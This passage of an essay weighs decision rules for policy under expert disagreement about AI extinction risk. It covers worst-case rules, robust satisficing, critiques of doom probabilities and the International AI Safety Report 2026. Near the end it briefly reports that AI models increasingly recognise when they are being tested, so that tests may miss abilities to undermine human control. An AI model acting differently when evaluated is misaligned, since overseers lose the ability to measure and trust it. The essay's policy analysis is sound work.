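A more permissive rule discards only the options that are never best. For every chance of heads, at least one of the three bets has an expected value of 2.4 or more, so the sure payment is never best. The reader discards it but may choose any of the bets. An even weaker rule discards an option only if the same alternative beats it at every probability in the set. This rule keeps the sure payment, because no single bet always beats it. Troffaes considers that a drawback, since someone who picks the bet on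 tails with a 20% chance and the hedged bet with an 80% chance can expect 2.4 however the coin lands. With only two options, the two permissive rules agree.

In the threshold example, the worst case is 20% whether or not the reader buys the measure. The worst-case rule therefore means using the concerned group's estimate, and it favours buying whenever L is above 50. If someone who puts the risk at 99.99% joined the debate, the rule would favour buying even when L is just above 10.

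Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, object that this rule gives too much weight to the most extreme probabilities. It also isn't reliably cautious, because any policy can look terrible in the worst case if some expert expects it to backfire. Suppose L is 100 and one expert puts the risk at 20% but thinks the measure would raise it to 22%. The worst expected loss is then 20 units without the measure and 23 with it, so under this rule the reader should do nothing.

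The weighted mix has a similar weakness, because it ignores how options perform at moderate probabilities. In this example it also has no advantage over pooling, since weighting the worst and best cases equally is the same as using the linear pool's 10.06%.

If the reader discards only options that are never best, they must take the measure when L is 10,000, because it is the better choice at every probability in the range. When L is 100 or 1,000, each option is better at some probabilities, so the reader may choose either. This rule reflects the disagreement but gives no help in the cases where the reader needs it most. Mogensen and Thorstad add that one probability in the set can make an option permissible even if all the others count strongly against it.

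Permissive rules can also cause trouble over a series of decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from the philosopher Adam Elga. A person with no idea of a coin's bias is offered a bet that loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, then a second bet with the payoffs reversed. Taking both guarantees a gain of 5. But someone who considers each bet separately may refuse both, and the worst-case rule would require them to. Some philosophers reply that a suitable rule can forbid refusing both, while others say that refusing both is a legitimate result of suspending judgement. This is a reason for governments to consider related safety measures together.

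Robust satisficing means choosing an option that is good enough under as many circumstances as possible. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, propose it for decisions in which trying to find the best option may be self-deceptive. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, use a version called Robust Decision Making. In a study that Mogensen and Thorstad describe, Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, and both together under 1,611 combinations of assumptions. They looked for a policy that was never much worse than the best one available. The combined policy could beat the tax alone if, for example, people's preferences varied and they learned about new technologies by adopting them.

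The approach works well in the threshold example when L is 1,000. Buying the measure is at most 0.88 units worse than doing nothing, while doing nothing could be 19 units worse than buying. If the reader can accept a result up to 1 unit worse than the best choice, buying is good enough at every probability in the range.

When L is 100, the answer depends on how the reader measures the range. If "good enough" means within half a unit of the best choice, doing nothing qualifies from 0.12% to 15% and buying from 5% to 20%. Buying covers slightly more of the range in percentage points, but doing nothing covers about three times as much in log-odds. This illustrates the main objection Mogensen and Thorstad raise, which is that counting circumstances may amount to assigning them probabilities after all. They think the objection may have an answer, and compare the rule with approval voting, in which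 people vote for every candidate they find acceptable.

### Are the probabilities fit for policy?

All of these rules rely on the experts' numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think governments should not rely on such numbers. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

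One way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers. Political events are harder, but a forecaster who wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro could at least look at other countries that had withdrawn from international agreements. For human extinction from AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

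Another way to estimate a risk is to calculate it from a tested theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids, because they know how the frequency of impacts falls with size and can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers estimate when advanced AI will arrive by comparing computers with the brain, but this doesn't address whether people will keep control of it.

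The remaining option is to rely on forecasters' records. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows every probability exactly and another who does too, but never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, reliably showing that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts from each using the logarithmic score, and about a trillion using the Brier score.

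These numbers are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck on ordinary events hides the difference between them. If both answered the same questions, roughly a thousand about events with a probability below 1% would be enough to tell them apart using the logarithmic score. But nobody has a thousand resolved questions about comparable AI disasters, so the practical objection still holds.

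Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that governments in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think a company that wants to release an open AI model deserves a better reason for a ban than a guess about the risk. They don't object to such forecasts as research or for private decisions, and they think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful for policy.

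They are also wary of multiplying a doubtful probability by an enormous loss. In the threshold example, if L is a billion units, a probability just above one in 100 million is enough to justify the measure. Someone who counts all the people who might ever live can make L at least that large, which would justify almost any precaution. The experts would then agree about the measure, but only because the assumed loss is so large that their estimates hardly matter.

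Critics attacked such estimates again in 2026, after Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade drew wide attention. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls a figure like this "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that combining baseless numbers produces only another baseless number. She also thinks talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as fraud and sexual blackmail. She is right about combining if all the experts are guessing from the same stories, but averaging can still help if each of them knows something relevant. The harms AI causes today deserve action, but they are not evidence that the larger risk is small.

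Harford makes a different objection, that even an accurate forecast may not help. He retells a story about a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The forecast might have been perfect, but the company hadn't asked whether people would use that power on mainframes or on laptops and games consoles. A probability of doom has the same limitation, because it doesn't show what would go wrong or what might prevent it.

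Some AI researchers would prefer a proper risk analysis. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he declined to take part in the 2023 survey partly for this reason, and he doubts that most respondents analysed the risks carefully. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replies that it is still worth knowing whether AI researchers are worried. That seems fair, but it is a reason to use the survey as evidence that many experts take the risk seriously, not to use its median in a calculation.

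### Can a government do without a number?

The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a decision implies a probability even if nobody states one. If a government accepts that L is 1,000 and that the measure would remove a tenth of the risk, then rejecting it on grounds of cost makes sense only if the risk is below 1%. Calling the risk "negligible" is also an estimate, though a vaguer one. According to Mogensen and Thorstad, the philosopher John Broome gives similar advice on climate policy. He accepts that the evidence doesn't fix exact probabilities, but recommends making the best estimates one can and maximising expected value.

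The reply is weaker if the government has other reasons for its decision, such as thinking the measure unjust or doubting that it would work. A decision can also imply a probability without justifying it, so although the reply shows that a government can't avoid judging the risk, it doesn't show that any expert's figure is a good basis for the judgement.

Narayanan and Kapoor make such a judgement themselves. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase the risk of extinction. Aryeh Englander, a commenter on their essay, objects that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it. He accepts their advice to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible, but adds that the policies should also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor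 could answer that those who want to restrict people's freedom carry the burden of proof, but that principle is not evidence about which policy is safer.

Another reply is that a rough estimate is often enough. When the threshold is 0.1%, a reader doesn't need to know whether the risk is 2% or 20%. But the rough estimate has to be on the right side of the threshold, and individual sceptics in the 2023 debate went as low as 0.0001%. Rough estimates are therefore most useful for cheap measures without serious side effects. For an expensive or coercive policy, Narayanan and Kapoor's objections are much stronger, because the decision may depend on the part of the estimate that nobody can defend.

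### Official practice

Governments have mostly avoided putting a single number on the risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) brings together the work of over 100 experts, with advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The contributors include people on both sides of the dispute. Kapoor was in the writing group, and Narayanan, Dietterich and Geoffrey Hinton were among the senior advisers.

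Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may entrench ineffective or harmful measures if they act too early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. On loss of control, Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They treat the risk as uncertain in likelihood and potentially extreme in severity, rather than averaging these views, and conclude that managing it could require substantial advance preparation.

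In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The study reported a separate median for each group, 20% for experts in AI forecasting and 8% for superforecasters. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, since it uses probabilities for milestones and not for extinction.

Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for AI progress to 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They call all four plausible and urge policymakers to make contingency plans for several of them. The Australian Department of Industry's summary, *International AI safety report 2026*, also reports this uncertainty and notes that the original report makes no specific policy recommendations.

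Unweighted scenarios can quickly go out of date. In the first scenario, progress stalls after 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a year in which AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A government that still gave all four scenarios equal attention would be preparing for at least one that has become very unlikely.

Official bodies in other fields give more guidance on likelihood. According to Mogensen and Thorstad, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high", and a separate ten-point likelihood scale on which each term stands for a range of probabilities. The two scales let it distinguish a well-supported 10% from a guess of 10%. When two studies of earthquake risk disagreed, the US Department of Energy went further and told engineers to use the medians.

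AI companies and some regulators are trying another approach, tying safeguards to what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that a few jurisdictions were turning some of these practices into law. Under an "if-then" commitment, for example, a company promises stronger protections if tests show that a model has a dangerous ability. People who disagree about the overall risk can accept such a rule, because sceptics expect it to impose little burden and people who are more worried expect it to take effect soon.

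However, someone still has to decide what level of danger should trigger the rule. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to tell when the risk of a model undermining human control is high enough to justify mandatory safeguards. Tests may also miss a model's ability to do this, since models increasingly recognise when researchers are testing them. A sceptic and a concerned expert could therefore agree on the form of the rule but disagree about how dangerous a model must be before it applies.
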